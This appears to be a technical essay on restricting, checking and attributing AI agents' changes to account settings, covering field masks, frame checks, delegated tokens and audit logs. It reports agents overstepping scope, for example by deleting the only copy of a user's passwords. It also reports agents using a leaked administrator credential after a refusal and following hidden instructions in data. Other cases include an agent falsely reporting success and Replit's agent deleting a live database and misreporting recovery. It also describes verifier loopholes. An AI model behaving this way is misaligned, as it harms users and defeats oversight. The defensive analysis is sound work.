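The model no longer has to reproduce five values correctly, which removes many accidents, but two risks remain. In this format the value `null` removes a field, so a model that fills unused inputs with `null` could delete the recovery address. The format also can't change one item in a list. Sharing permissions on a folder are often a list of people, so an agent that adds one colleague has to resend everyone else and could drop or invent a name.

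A partial update doesn't restrict the agent to the requested fields, since an update that names two fields changes both. Hoffman and Snell leave it to the server to decide whether a change is appropriate and whether the sender is allowed to request it.

A field mask adds a limit. In Google's *Field masks*, it is a list of field names that accompanies the new values. The service updates the fields on the list and ignores the rest, even if the request contains new values for them. With this mask, the unwanted change to `security_alerts` has no effect:

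```
PATCH /settings?update_mask=marketing_email

{ "marketing_email": false, "security_alerts": false }
```

APIs differ in how they handle a request without a mask. Google's general rule is to update every field that has a value in the request, which here would mean both fields. But for one Google Cloud service, leaving out the mask overwrites all fields, according to the reference page *google.cloud.apigateway v1.types.UpdateApiRequest*. An asterisk in the mask requests full replacement. A mask that names too many fields can also do harm. In *Patch Endpoints and Field Masks in Update Requests*, a developer guide from the website builder Wix, a single masked request updates a phone number and clears an email address.

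The developer's code should therefore build the mask from the approved change and refuse any request whose mask is missing or contains an asterisk. If the model writes the mask, it can include unapproved fields. The code should also return an error when the request contains values for fields outside the mask, although Google's rule is to ignore them. An agent that tries to turn off `security_alerts` when that wasn't part of the approved change has probably misread the user, and ignoring the value would hide the mistake.

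Unlike a general tool for updating settings, a single-purpose tool fixes which field a call can change. For example, `set_marketing_email` accepts only on or off, so no call to it can change `security_alerts`. Approval rules are also easier to write because they can go by the tool's name alone. Google's rules similarly keep side effects out of general update methods and put them in separate custom methods. Changing `recovery_email` should trigger a fresh sign-in and a notice to the old address, so it should have its own tool.

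A long list of tools seems manageable, although a common objection is that a large product would need hundreds of them, which might confuse the model. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 420 office tasks in environments with 135 to 198 functions each. Some agents received every function's description, while others had to search for the ones they needed. Of 50 combinations of model and agent software that ran both ways, 30 did better with search, 19 did worse and one tied. The typical difference was about one percentage point. However, the study didn't test tools split this finely. The model can still call the wrong tool, so the developer has to withhold the dangerous ones or put them behind approval.

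Credentials can enforce the limit below the level of any tool. In the database PostgreSQL, a developer can give the assistant's account permission to update particular columns:

```
GRANT UPDATE (marketing_email, version) ON settings TO assistant;
```

If a database account's only write permission is to update one column, the database rejects any statement that changes another column, even one the agent wrote. The permission covers that column for every user, so the service must separately limit the agent to one user's record.

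Many companies give an agent the user's rights instead. *Security Guide*, the documentation for a framework that runs agents on Salesforce, describes an agent that can't write to fields the requesting user can't edit. Workato's *Agent Studio security* describes the same principle for a product that connects agents to a firm's other software. This works well for shared customer records, which staff have different rights to edit. It does little to limit changes to the sample record, because the record's owner may edit nearly everything in it.

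Credentials can also restrict the wrong operations. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents the minimum permissions that database vendors recommend for an application. On most of the systems tested, an agent with those permissions couldn't delete a whole table but could still delete its rows. On PostgreSQL and three other systems, agents destroyed original rows almost as often as they did with the default permissions. Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from deletions requested by a hidden instruction in the data. The agents ran on small open models, and Kaya and colleagues added this analysis after seeing their first results, so the proportions may not hold for stronger agents.

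The same experiment shows why an agent shouldn't be able to find a more powerful credential. The researchers had left an administrator's credential in an application table. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, an agent read and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request. One model, however, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it.

### Comparing the record before and after

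All these measures restrict what an agent can request. The service can also check what a write did before making it permanent. Let F be the set of approved fields, and let C be the set of fields whose value differs before and after the write. For a field f, write old(f) and new(f) for its two values and approved(f) for the value the approver accepted:

```
C = { f : new(f) ≠ old(f) }

Save only if   C ⊆ F
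        and    new(f) = approved(f) for every f in F
```

The first condition, that C is contained in F, stops changes nobody approved. The second stops a write that omits the approved change or saves the wrong value. Computer scientists call the first the frame condition and the second the postcondition, according to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026).

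As written, the rule would refuse every change, because each save increases `version` (from 41 to 42, for example) and `version` is never in F. The service needs a short list, U, of fields that the system updates itself, and the first condition becomes C ⊆ F ∪ U. The exemption should be as tight as possible. For example, the version may go up by exactly one, and a "last updated" time may move only to the present. Similarly, *Task Success Is Not Enough* lets an agent mark an email as read without permission only if the agent also did something else to that email, such as replying to it.

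The comparison belongs inside a database transaction, a group of steps that the database either keeps or discards as a whole:

```
begin transaction
    lock the record and copy it
    apply the write
    read the record again
    C = the fields whose values differ
    if C ⊆ F ∪ U and every field in F holds its approved value:
        commit
    else:
        roll back and report C
```

The lock stops the user's own edits on another device from appearing in C. For "stop the marketing emails", F contains only `marketing_email`, and its approved value is off. The check gives these results:

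| What the write did | Fields in C, apart from `version` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turned `marketing_email` off | `marketing_email` | Saved |
| Turned `marketing_email` and `security_alerts` off | `marketing_email`, `security_alerts` | Refused, because `security_alerts` is not in F |
| Turned `marketing_email` off and put back an old time zone | `marketing_email`, `timezone` | Refused, because `timezone` is not in F |
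| Turned off `security_alerts` by mistake | `security_alerts` | Refused under both conditions |
| Saved the record unchanged, though the agent reported success | None | Refused, because `marketing_email` is still on |

The check compares results, so it works however the agent phrased its request. Rules that inspect the request are easier to evade. Zhong and colleagues describe coding agents whose software blocked the usual command for deleting files, but a line of Python could still delete them. Their file system holds every change until the user accepts it and lets the agent see the effects of its own commands. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the extra changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so it was up to the user to reject them. A settings service could likewise send C back to an agent after refusing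 a write, but it shouldn't let the agent approve the extra change.

### Where the check gets difficult

Changing one setting can also change another, as when the sample service's own code turns `marketing_email` on whenever `data_sharing` goes on. If the user approves only `data_sharing`, C contains both fields, and the check blocks a change the user wanted. To avoid this, the service can do a trial run first. It applies the write inside a transaction, records C, rolls everything back and shows the user both changes. If the user approves, F contains both fields. This is better than adding `marketing_email` to U, which would let agents change it at will. The trial can't reveal effects outside the database, such as data sent to another company, so the developer has to describe those separately and keep them out of the trial.

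A vague request doesn't determine F, the set of fields that may change. "Make my account more private" could mean turning `marketing_email` off, or replacing a recovery address whose inbox a relative can read. The most obvious field, `data_sharing`, is already off. The agent should tell the user this and ask what else they had in mind, because the check can't run until someone has settled F.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested an instruction telling three models to stop and ask before any write that reached an outside party or an object the user hadn't named. On 115 tasks, unauthorised writes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks that met the user's goal also fell, by 13 to 17 points. The whole loss came from the 70 clear tasks, because the ambiguous tasks counted as meeting their goals regardless. The models no longer completed about a quarter of the clear tasks, though they would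 complete some of these if real users answered their questions. Even with the instruction, the models made unauthorised writes in 5% to 12% of runs, which is a reason to enforce the rule in software.

In a bulk change, F has to list records as well as fields. If an administrator asks an agent to turn off marketing email for 40 people in the sales department, F contains 40 pairs, each naming one person's record and the field `marketing_email`. The service has to compare the whole table, because a check on field names alone would let the agent change the right setting for the wrong people. This kind of error was common on the clear tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where 103 of 148 unauthorised writes were to an object that the user hadn't authorised the model to change at all.

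The service should fix the list of people when the change is approved, so that someone who joins the department an hour later doesn't lose their emails too. It also has to convert relative changes into final values. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to raise the totals on Turkish customers' orders by 10%. If the approver accepts "add 10%" and the write runs twice, the totals go up by 21%. If the approver accepts the final amounts instead, the service rejects the repeat under the second condition of the check.

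Comparing the whole table also reveals records that shouldn't exist. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a study of agents in company workflows, describes a model that couldn't find an existing incident report and created a new one instead of updating it. The original record was unchanged, so a check for extra edits to that record would have found nothing.

The agent can also choose the right field and store the wrong value. In one OfficePrism task, a user back from leave asks an agent to turn off an email auto-reply. The agent, Claude Code running Kimi K3, found the right account and called the right tool, but it sent the word "False" as text instead of the true-or-false value `false`. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success, quoting the saved record as proof. Software commonly treats any non-empty text as true, so the auto-reply stayed on.

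Here C contains only the field the user asked to change, so the first condition passes. The second condition catches the mistake only if the comparison checks data types. If the code converts both values to lower-case text, "False" and `false` become identical and the check passes. It would be simpler for the server to reject text in an on-or-off field from the start.

### Who decides which fields may change

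The check depends on F being correct. If the model that makes the write also supplies F, the same misreading can affect both. For example, a model that interprets "stop the marketing emails" as including security alerts will put both fields in F, and the service will save both changes. The check would still catch unrequested changes caused by stale values, linked settings or faulty tools, but not those caused by a misread request or an attacker's instruction.

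Models are much better at respecting a stated limit than at inferring one. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents ordinary tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. On matched tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. In one task, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder that held some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

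Qu and colleagues encountered this gap while building their own benchmark. They argue that a prompt that spells out the limits no longer tests whether an agent can infer them. The gap is mildly encouraging for developers, because telling the agent what F contains takes almost no effort. It also suggests that the model shouldn't derive F itself, since users rarely write out what they don't want.

The approver can determine F instead. The gate already stores the exact field and value, so F is whatever the approver accepted, and the check ensures that the service saves nothing else. However, the approver may accept a bad request without noticing. For common changes, a developer can avoid both problems with a button such as "Stop marketing emails", for which ordinary code sets F to `marketing_email`. A separate model could also derive F from the user's words alone, before the agent opens any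 email that might contain an attacker's text, though it could still misread the user.

People do not always agree on whether a user has authorised a write. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three volunteers judged 106 writes and reached no majority for yes or no on 28 of them. They agreed with the benchmark's answer on 72 of the other 78. These results support applying a fixed rule to most requests and asking the user about the rest.

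### How researchers measure collateral changes

Benchmarks use a similar comparison. A program copies the data before an agent starts and again when it finishes, then looks for differences beyond those expected from the task. An early example is AppWorld, published in 2024, in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, such as one for payments. Its tests check whether the requested change happened and whether anything else changed unexpectedly.

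*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies the idea more strictly in replicas of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services. Every added, deleted or altered record must match the task's list of expected changes. Only named fields, such as the time of the last update, are exempt, and these serve as U. The agent fails the task if anything else differs, even if it did the rest well.

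The benchmarks differ in what they count, so their results aren't directly comparable:

| Benchmark | What agents did | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pysklo and colleagues | 224 tasks in four office services, with nine models | A missing change or any unexplained one | 29% to 76% of tasks passed, depending on the model |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, with 11 models | Any write the user hadn't authorised | 15.2% of runs |
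| Qu and colleagues | 500 coding scenarios, about 7,500 runs in four products | An action outside the task's scope that set off one of the planted traps | 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on product and model |
| Liu and colleagues | 420 office tasks, with 124 combinations of model, agent software and tool access | A wrong answer or a wrong final database | 22.6% to 76.4% of tasks passed |

The pass rates in the first and last rows are lowered both by agents that did too little and by agents that did too much, so they reveal little about collateral changes alone. The other two rows measure only collateral changes, but their figures depend on which actions the researchers counted. If *Task Success Is Not Enough* excused every extra action on an object the user had asked the model to change, its rate would fall from 15.2% to 13.3%. If it counted only writes that people outside the organisation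 could see, the rate would be 7.6%. The first of these rules would be wrong for settings, because it would excuse an agent that turned off `security_alerts` while making a requested change to the same record.

In Qu and colleagues' results, the software around the model affected overstepping more than the choice of model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in another product. The tests used coding tasks and models that are no longer the newest.

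Traps catch only the mistakes that researchers anticipated. *SNARE* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, therefore also counts a run as overstepping if the files differ afterwards in any way the user didn't ask for, including deletions, which a check for new files alone would miss.

Tests that compare the whole database can still miss errors. Abrich showed this by adding deliberate mistakes to correct solutions to AppWorld tasks. In one task, an agent asks colleagues for their share of a dinner bill. Abrich sent the last payment request twice, and the tests still passed because they matched each request to the person who owed money and counted two identical requests to one person as one. Abrich found this fault in two of 16 groups of tasks and fixed it by adding a test that counted the new records. In 29 failed runs from AppWorld's own published trials, an agent also sent the same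 payment request twice.

A gap like this also affects training, because some developers reward agents for passing these tests. Abrich identified three training methods that would give the duplicate request the same full reward as the correct solution.

WorkArena, a benchmark in which agents fill in forms on the business platform ServiceNow, had a different fault. A script in the web page set a flag whenever an agent changed a field outside the task. Submitting the form loaded a new page and wiped the flag. When Abrich ran the test once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which he had filled in an extra field. Abrich chose these mistakes after reading the test code, so the numbers don't measure how often agents make them. But a service still has to compute C from the stored record, because an agent's own clicks can erase anything kept in the page.

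## Recording that an agent made the change

Comparing a record before and after a write shows which fields changed, but not who changed them. That takes attribution, which means recording which agent made a change, for whom, and who approved it. It is easy for the sample service's own assistant, because the service's code runs every tool call and can add the assistant's name to the log. An outside agent is harder. If the user, Sam, gives a personal agent the account password, the agent signs in as Sam and the log entry looks like this:

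```
10:05   sam   recovery_email   sam@home.example → sam@work.example
```

### What a missing name costs

Sam may never have wanted this change, but whoever handles the complaint will find that someone signed in with Sam's password and changed the address. The entry would look the same if Sam had made the change and forgotten, if a thief had the password, or if the agent had followed a hidden instruction in an email. Many services also log the device and network address, which might reveal an agent running in a distant data centre but wouldn't reveal one running on Sam's own laptop.

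In security, non-repudiation means having records good enough that nobody can credibly deny an action they took. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two NIST identity specialists, warns that sharing credentials with agents creates gaps in accountability, especially in finance and health care. With shared credentials, neither Sam nor the service can prove whether Sam or the agent made the change.

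Recording the agent's name also lets an investigator find every other change the agent made with one query. Without it, if a faulty agent altered 300 people's recovery addresses, the log would record 300 people each changing their own. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide by Anthropic's deputy security chief, compares an agent that goes wrong to an insider who abuses legitimate access. It cites a survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, which is far too long given how fast agents work.

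In October 2026, Axios reported that customers of large US banks were giving personal agents their usernames and passwords, against most banks' rules. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes an agent that called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, replied that most of the activity came from agents that customers had authorised, and distinguished these from rogue agents that could amount to a cyberattack.

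That distinction is reasonable, but a bank can't apply it if both kinds of agent log in with a valid password. Mother Jones reports that a senior bank official told Axios that banks have difficulty telling one agent from another, and telling an agent with a customer's permission from one that has gone rogue. Fraud software doesn't solve this. In Banker & Tradesman's *AI Agent Shoppers Challenge Lenders’ Fraud-Fighting Tools, Experts Say*, an executive at a banking group describes tools that study typing rhythm and mouse movements and block whatever seems to be a bot. These tools therefore block a useful agent that types like a machine, and if an agent passes for a person, the bank logs it as the customer.

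Nobody knows how common this is. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Charles Schwab was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, but a firm can count only the agents it recognises.

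### Three ways for an agent to sign in

Suppose Sam asks an outside agent called `home-agent` to stop the marketing emails. The log entry depends on how the agent signs in:

```
Borrowed identity   10:05   sam                   marketing_email   on → off
Delegated token     10:05   sam, via home-agent   marketing_email   on → off
Own account         10:05   home-agent            marketing_email   on → off
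```

When Sam gives an agent the account password or lets it work in a browser that is already signed in, the service receives what looks like Sam's own request. The same thing can happen without a password through OAuth, the usual way for one application to get access to an account on another. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the OAuth standard for token exchange, defines "impersonation", in which the agent receives a token that makes it "indistinguishable" from the user within whatever rights the token covers.

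To stop an agent that has Sam's password, Sam has to change the password and end every open session, including Sam's own. An impersonation token is easier to contain because the service that issues it can limit its scope or lifetime, but the log still shows only Sam. With either credential, an approval gate inside the application also fails because it can't distinguish the agent's requests from Sam's.

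With a delegated token, the agent keeps its own identity and uses some of Sam's rights. The token exchange standard supports this in roughly the following steps:

1. Sam signs in at the service's login server and agrees that `home-agent` may change `marketing_email`.
2. The agent's software sends the login server two tokens, one representing Sam and one representing the agent.
3. The login server checks both and issues a new token that contains both identities.
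4. The agent sends the new token with the write. The service checks that the token covers this field, saves the change and copies both identities into the log.

The contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://settings.example",
  "sub": "sam",
  "act": { "sub": "home-agent" },
  "scope": "marketing_email:write",
  "exp": 1796465700
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token and `aud` is the service that should accept it. The first `sub`, short for subject, is the person whose rights the agent is using. The `act` entry, short for actor, identifies the agent. `scope` limits what the agent may do, and `exp` is when the token expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. The login server normally signs the token, so the agent can't change these lines without invalidating it.

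Sam can now withdraw the agent's access without changing the password, but the withdrawal may not take effect immediately. Jones and colleagues explain that a token exchange doesn't tightly link the original token to the new one, so cancelling the original doesn't automatically cancel the new one. Some login servers cancel both, but the standard doesn't require it. Having the new token expire after a few minutes limits the damage.

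The agent's name can also be lost at several points during delegation. If the agent's software sends only Sam's token in step 2, the result is impersonation. Even if it sends both tokens, the login server's policy decides whether the new token contains both identities. The service then has to copy `act` into its log, which developers can easily forget because the write works without it.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that many services infer the agent from `client_id`, the identifier of the registered application, instead of using `act`. This fails when one application runs many agents, because they all share the same `client_id`.

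In the third arrangement, the agent has its own account and credentials, and Sam shares the settings record with it as he would share a document with a colleague. Disabling that account stops the agent everywhere it uses the account, and nobody else has to sign in again. This suits an agent that has one narrow job and doesn't act for a particular user, such as one that runs a nightly clean-up.

Giving the agent its own account works less well when it takes requests from many people. If 500 employees use one assistant, the log lists the assistant for every change and doesn't show who asked for it. The account also needs access to all 500 records, so an employee could use the assistant to change a colleague's settings without having permission to do so. The service would have to record the requester separately and check that person's rights on every call.

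Clinton thinks accountability is clearest when an agent either has its own single-purpose account or works for a person who is at the keyboard. He argues that incidents become impossible to explain when an agent uses someone's delegated identity in systems that person isn't watching. This is a fair criticism of delegated tokens, because the sample token shows that Sam let `home-agent` change a field, but not that Sam knew about this change at 10:05. A delegated token is still the best of the three for a personal setting, provided that the log also records the approval.

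### Separate agent accounts in Windows

Microsoft is building separate accounts for AI agents into Windows. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) introduced them for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in a person's applications. Copilot Actions runs under its own standard account instead of the user's. The user can share files with it, as with a family member, and withdraw that access later.

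The feature went to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of the system. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), it was off by default as of December 2025, and only an administrator could turn it on, which enabled it for everyone who used the device. In the newest test versions, users could also choose, for each agent, whether it could always open six common folders, such as Documents and Pictures, had to ask every time, or could never open them.

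On the same page, Microsoft sets a goal that goes beyond the preview, that all of an agent's actions be "distinguishable from those taken by a user". It also says Windows should be able to use a tamper-evident audit log, in which later alterations would show, to verify what agents did. Microsoft lists this among its principles but doesn't describe a working log.

By June 2026, Microsoft had announced an early preview of a toolkit that lets developers run agents inside containers, which restrict what a program can reach (*Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026). In one type, session isolation, the agent has its own Windows session and account. Windows gives the agent a local ID or an identity from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations, and attributes all activity from the container to that identity. The first version supported only sessions without an interactive desktop,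 and Microsoft left further capabilities for later releases.

GitHub's command-line coding agent has adopted process isolation, a lighter type that keeps the agent inside the user's own environment. Microsoft describes the separate identity only for session isolation, so the Windows log may not distinguish the coding agent's commands from the programmer's.

Even a finished version would identify the agent only on the PC. If Copilot Actions opens a browser in its own session and signs in to the sample service with Sam's password, Windows can record that the agent ran the browser, but the service still logs Sam as the user. An investigator would have to match the times in the service's log with those in the log on Sam's computer.

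### What a full attribution includes

The name of an agent answers only the first question that someone might ask about a change. A full attribution has five parts:

| What to record | Example | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | `home-agent` | What else the same agent changed |
| The model version | The exact version of the language model that ran | Whether the trouble began with an upgrade |
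| The requester | Sam | Whose instruction the agent was following |
| The approver | Sam, by a fresh sign-in at 10:04 | Who released the change, and on what proof |
| The rule, if nobody approved it | "The nightly job may turn off `marketing_email`", created by Sam on 3 November | Why the software didn't ask |

The model version matters in an audit record because an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour when nothing else about it changes. Clinton gives an example from Anthropic, which uses an agent to help with security incidents. The agent could read logs, post in the chat service Slack and draft reports. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During a later incident, the agent found the cause before any human had arrived, then asked a second agent that could write code for a fix. A person reviewed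 the fix before it went live, so no harm followed. But an investigator who knew only the agent's name, tools and instructions would have found nothing to explain the new behaviour.

The approver field should contain a person's name only if a person approved the change. If a screening model allowed it, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the entry should identify that model and leave the approver blank. Otherwise it will look as if a person reviewed the change. Each rule that allows changes without approval should also have a recorded author, because those changes depend on that person's earlier decision.

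Some of these details may exist only in the software that runs the agent. Anthropic's Cowork can send a company's monitoring system a record of every tool call, with the inputs, the result and the user's identity. But as of July 2026, Cowork's activity didn't appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs. Clinton acknowledges that customers need it included.

None of the five parts shows whether an attacker was steering the agent. Enterprise Security Tech's report on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners describes compromised agents that approve payments or alter contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log. The names narrow the search, but someone still has to check whether the change made sense.

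### When one agent calls another

Suppose Sam tells `home-agent` to "cut down on email". `home-agent` passes the job to a second agent, `inbox-helper`, as "turn off email notifications", and `inbox-helper` switches off `security_alerts`. An audit entry that named only `inbox-helper` would point an investigator to the wrong agent, because `inbox-helper` did what it was told and the mistake happened when `home-agent` reworded Sam's request.

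The token exchange standard can record such a chain by placing one `act` entry inside another:

```
"sub": "sam",
"act": {
  "sub": "inbox-helper",
  "act": { "sub": "home-agent" }
}
```

The outer entry identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed the job on. Under the standard, the service may consider only Sam and `inbox-helper` when it decides whether to allow the write. It can log `home-agent`'s part in the chain but can't refuse the write because of it.

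Chains get longer when they cross companies. McGuinness describes an employee whose agent books a business trip. The request goes from her employer's login system to a travel company, and then to its internal booking software. Each system issues its own token, so the chain survives only if each one copies it correctly. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain across exchanges. They propose six formats in the draft, whose contributors include staff of Oracle and JPMorgan Chase. Some of the formats disclose the whole chain and others only part of it.

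Agents can also pass work along without exchanging tokens. Anthropic's incident agent asked for its code fix in a Slack message, and the company reconstructed the episode from logs of the model's reasoning. Signed tokens wouldn't have recorded that request. A developer could give each user request an ID and have every agent include it in its messages and log entries, but this works only if all the agents follow the convention.

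### Standards that are still in draft

The token exchange standard dates from 2020 and covers any software that acts for someone else. Its sample token shows an administrator acting for a user. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the standard and is now working out how to apply it and related standards to AI agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use existing standards and defines no new protocol. An IETF working group has adopted this draft as the basis for its own document. The draft's contributors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, so products are more likely to follow the result.

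Other drafts address narrower problems. IETF's *OAuth Entity Profiles* (2026) adds a token field that shows whether the subject is a user, a service or an AI agent. With it, the sample service could send every agent's write to the approval gate without keeping its own list of agents. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025) adds a step in which the user explicitly consents to a particular agent. McGuinness proposes common rules for `act` across several kinds of token, because services now handle it differently. IETF drafts expire within six months unless someone renews them, and many never become standards.

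NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to tie those actions back to a person's authorisation. The paper doesn't answer these questions. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk in November. The demonstration project was still only planned then, and NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (where "SI" stands for super intelligence), was still inviting comments.

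The first phase of NIST's project covers agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't help a bank that finds a stranger's agent in a customer's account. NIST acknowledges that consumer services are harder, because the service doesn't control the agent and may not be able to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is exploring how to issue agents credentials tied to a user, but this work is also at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

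The banks are offering approved connections. Citi lets some outside services read account data but doesn't allow agents to log in to accounts, and Schwab is developing a connection that would let agents look up balances but not move money. These connections identify the agent and limit what it can do. But they are read-only, so a customer who wants an agent to change a setting, such as a contact address, still has to give it their password or make the change themselves.

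### Who is responsible for the change

Labelling changes as an agent's work can also hide a person's part in them. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to relax a company's sign-in rule, reads the proposal and approves it, and an intruder gets in a week later. If the log entry reads "changed by AI", the administrator can use it to blame the agent. Borrowed identity has an advantage here because whoever lends out a password is accountable for what is done with it. Clinton applies the same principle to Cowork, holding the person at the keyboard accountable for the outcome, as for anything else done with their credentials.

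The remedy is to record the agent and the approver in separate fields. Two industry coalitions asked NIST for "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution", according to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. For the sign-in rule, the entry would be:

```
changed_by:     policy-agent
requested_by:   dana
approved_by:    dana
```

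The entry names both Dana and the agent, so Dana's responsibility for the change stays visible and the company can still find everything else the agent changed. The entry also shows that nobody else checked Dana's request. The software should show both names wherever other people see the change, because colleagues will read "changed by AI" on the settings page long before anyone opens the log.

Separate fields can be unfair to the approver, though. An entry in `approved_by` proves only that someone clicked a button, and NIST warns that approval fatigue undermines the accountability approval is supposed to provide. Someone who saw only "Allow this action?" deserves less blame than someone who read the old value, the new value and the consequences. Much of the fault in the first case belongs to whoever designed the screen, so the service should be able to show later what the approver saw.

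The names don't determine who pays for a mistake either. Experts interviewed by Banker & Tradesman said customers may blame their bank for an agent's error even though they authorised the agent themselves. According to IBTimes UK, responsibility for a loss would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contracts involved. Bank of America is working out who would be liable for payments that an AI agent authorises, and its chief executive wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account. Under such a rule, many disputes would depend on whether the approver field contains the customer's name and what proof the bank has that the customer made the decision.

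## What the audit log holds and how it supports undoing a change

The approver's name is of little use in a dispute unless the same record holds what that person approved and what the software then saved. Suppose Sam asks the sample service's own assistant to "use my work address if I get locked out", then signs in again to approve the change. A complete entry in the audit log might be:

```
entry:          1087
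time:           2026-12-05 10:05:12 UTC
record:         settings/sam, version 41 → 42
field:          recovery_email
old_value:      sam@home.example
new_value:      sam@work.example
changed_by:     settings-assistant (and its exact model version)
requested_by:   sam
approved_by:    sam, fresh sign-in at 10:04
change_digest:  5b0e...c371
result:         SAVED
```

Each item answers a question that someone may ask months later:

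| Item | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|
| Time | What else happened around then, and whether the approval had expired |
| Record | Whose settings changed, and whether any version is missing from the log |
| Field | Which setting to check |
| Old value | What to put back |
| New value | What took effect |
| Agent, requester and approver | Who made the change, for whom and on whose authority |
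| Digest of the approved change | Whether the software saved what the approver accepted |
| Result | Whether the change happened at all |

The digest is useful only if the service also keeps the proposed change that the approver saw. An investigator can then recompute the digest from the stored proposal, compare it with the one in the log, and check that the proposal names the same field and value as the log entry. If the proposal and the entry don't match, the fault lies in the software, not in Sam's decision.

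UT Austin's lecture calls such a record a receipt and adds the predicted effects alongside the observed ones, the conditions that the software rechecked just before the write, a way to reverse the change, and the ID of the affected object in the outside system. That ID matters when a firm's agent changes settings in another company's product, because it may be the only link between the two companies' logs.

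### Refused and expired requests

A log of saved changes alone can make an attack look like routine business. Suppose an agent has read a hidden instruction and keeps proposing the attacker's address:

```
09:40   recovery_email   sam@home.example → help@reset.example   REFUSED by sam
09:52   recovery_email   sam@home.example → help@reset.example   EXPIRED
10:05   recovery_email   sam@home.example → help@reset.example   SAVED, approved by sam
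```

If the service logged only saved changes, an investigator would find one approved change of address. The other two lines show that Sam had already rejected this address and probably approved it by mistake. They also let the service act earlier, for example by suspending the agent after the first refusal of a high-harm change.

Organisations also need a record of refusals to detect approval fatigue, because they can't calculate an approval rate from approvals alone. Expired requests need their own label, because a refusal records a decision, while an expiry may only mean that the reviewer was away. Cloudscape advises showing users this difference too, by changing the label "User consent required" to a statement that the user declined.

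Developers can easily lose the record of a refused change. When the field check finds an unapproved change, the database rolls back the whole transaction, including any log entry written inside it. The service therefore has to log the refusal separately, after the rollback.

### Why the application has to write the log

In many products, the only account users get of an agent's work is the agent's own. In the best-known example of what can go wrong, Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025 while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking" over empty query results.

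According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described the feature. However, the guide described rollbacks as covering the development environment, so it was unclear what would happen to a live database.

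Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, so the agent was right about the damage and wrong about the remedy. Lemkin could not tell which part of its account was right without testing the system. Most of the detail comes from his posts and screenshots, and nobody can check the agent's claim to have panicked. Still, his experience is consistent with UT Austin's lecture, which lists any record other than the agent's own account among the missing safeguards. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

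With an independent record of the commands that ran and the available backups, Lemkin would not have had to rely on the agent for that information. The record would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent had write access to the live data. Replit responded to the deletion by separating development databases from live ones.

A model answers questions about its past actions by generating text from whatever is in its conversation. If the software has shortened that conversation, the tool call may be gone, and the model may deny making a change that is recorded in the database. Even a model that still has the saved record can misread it, as the agent in the office tests did when it quoted "False" as proof that an auto-reply was off.

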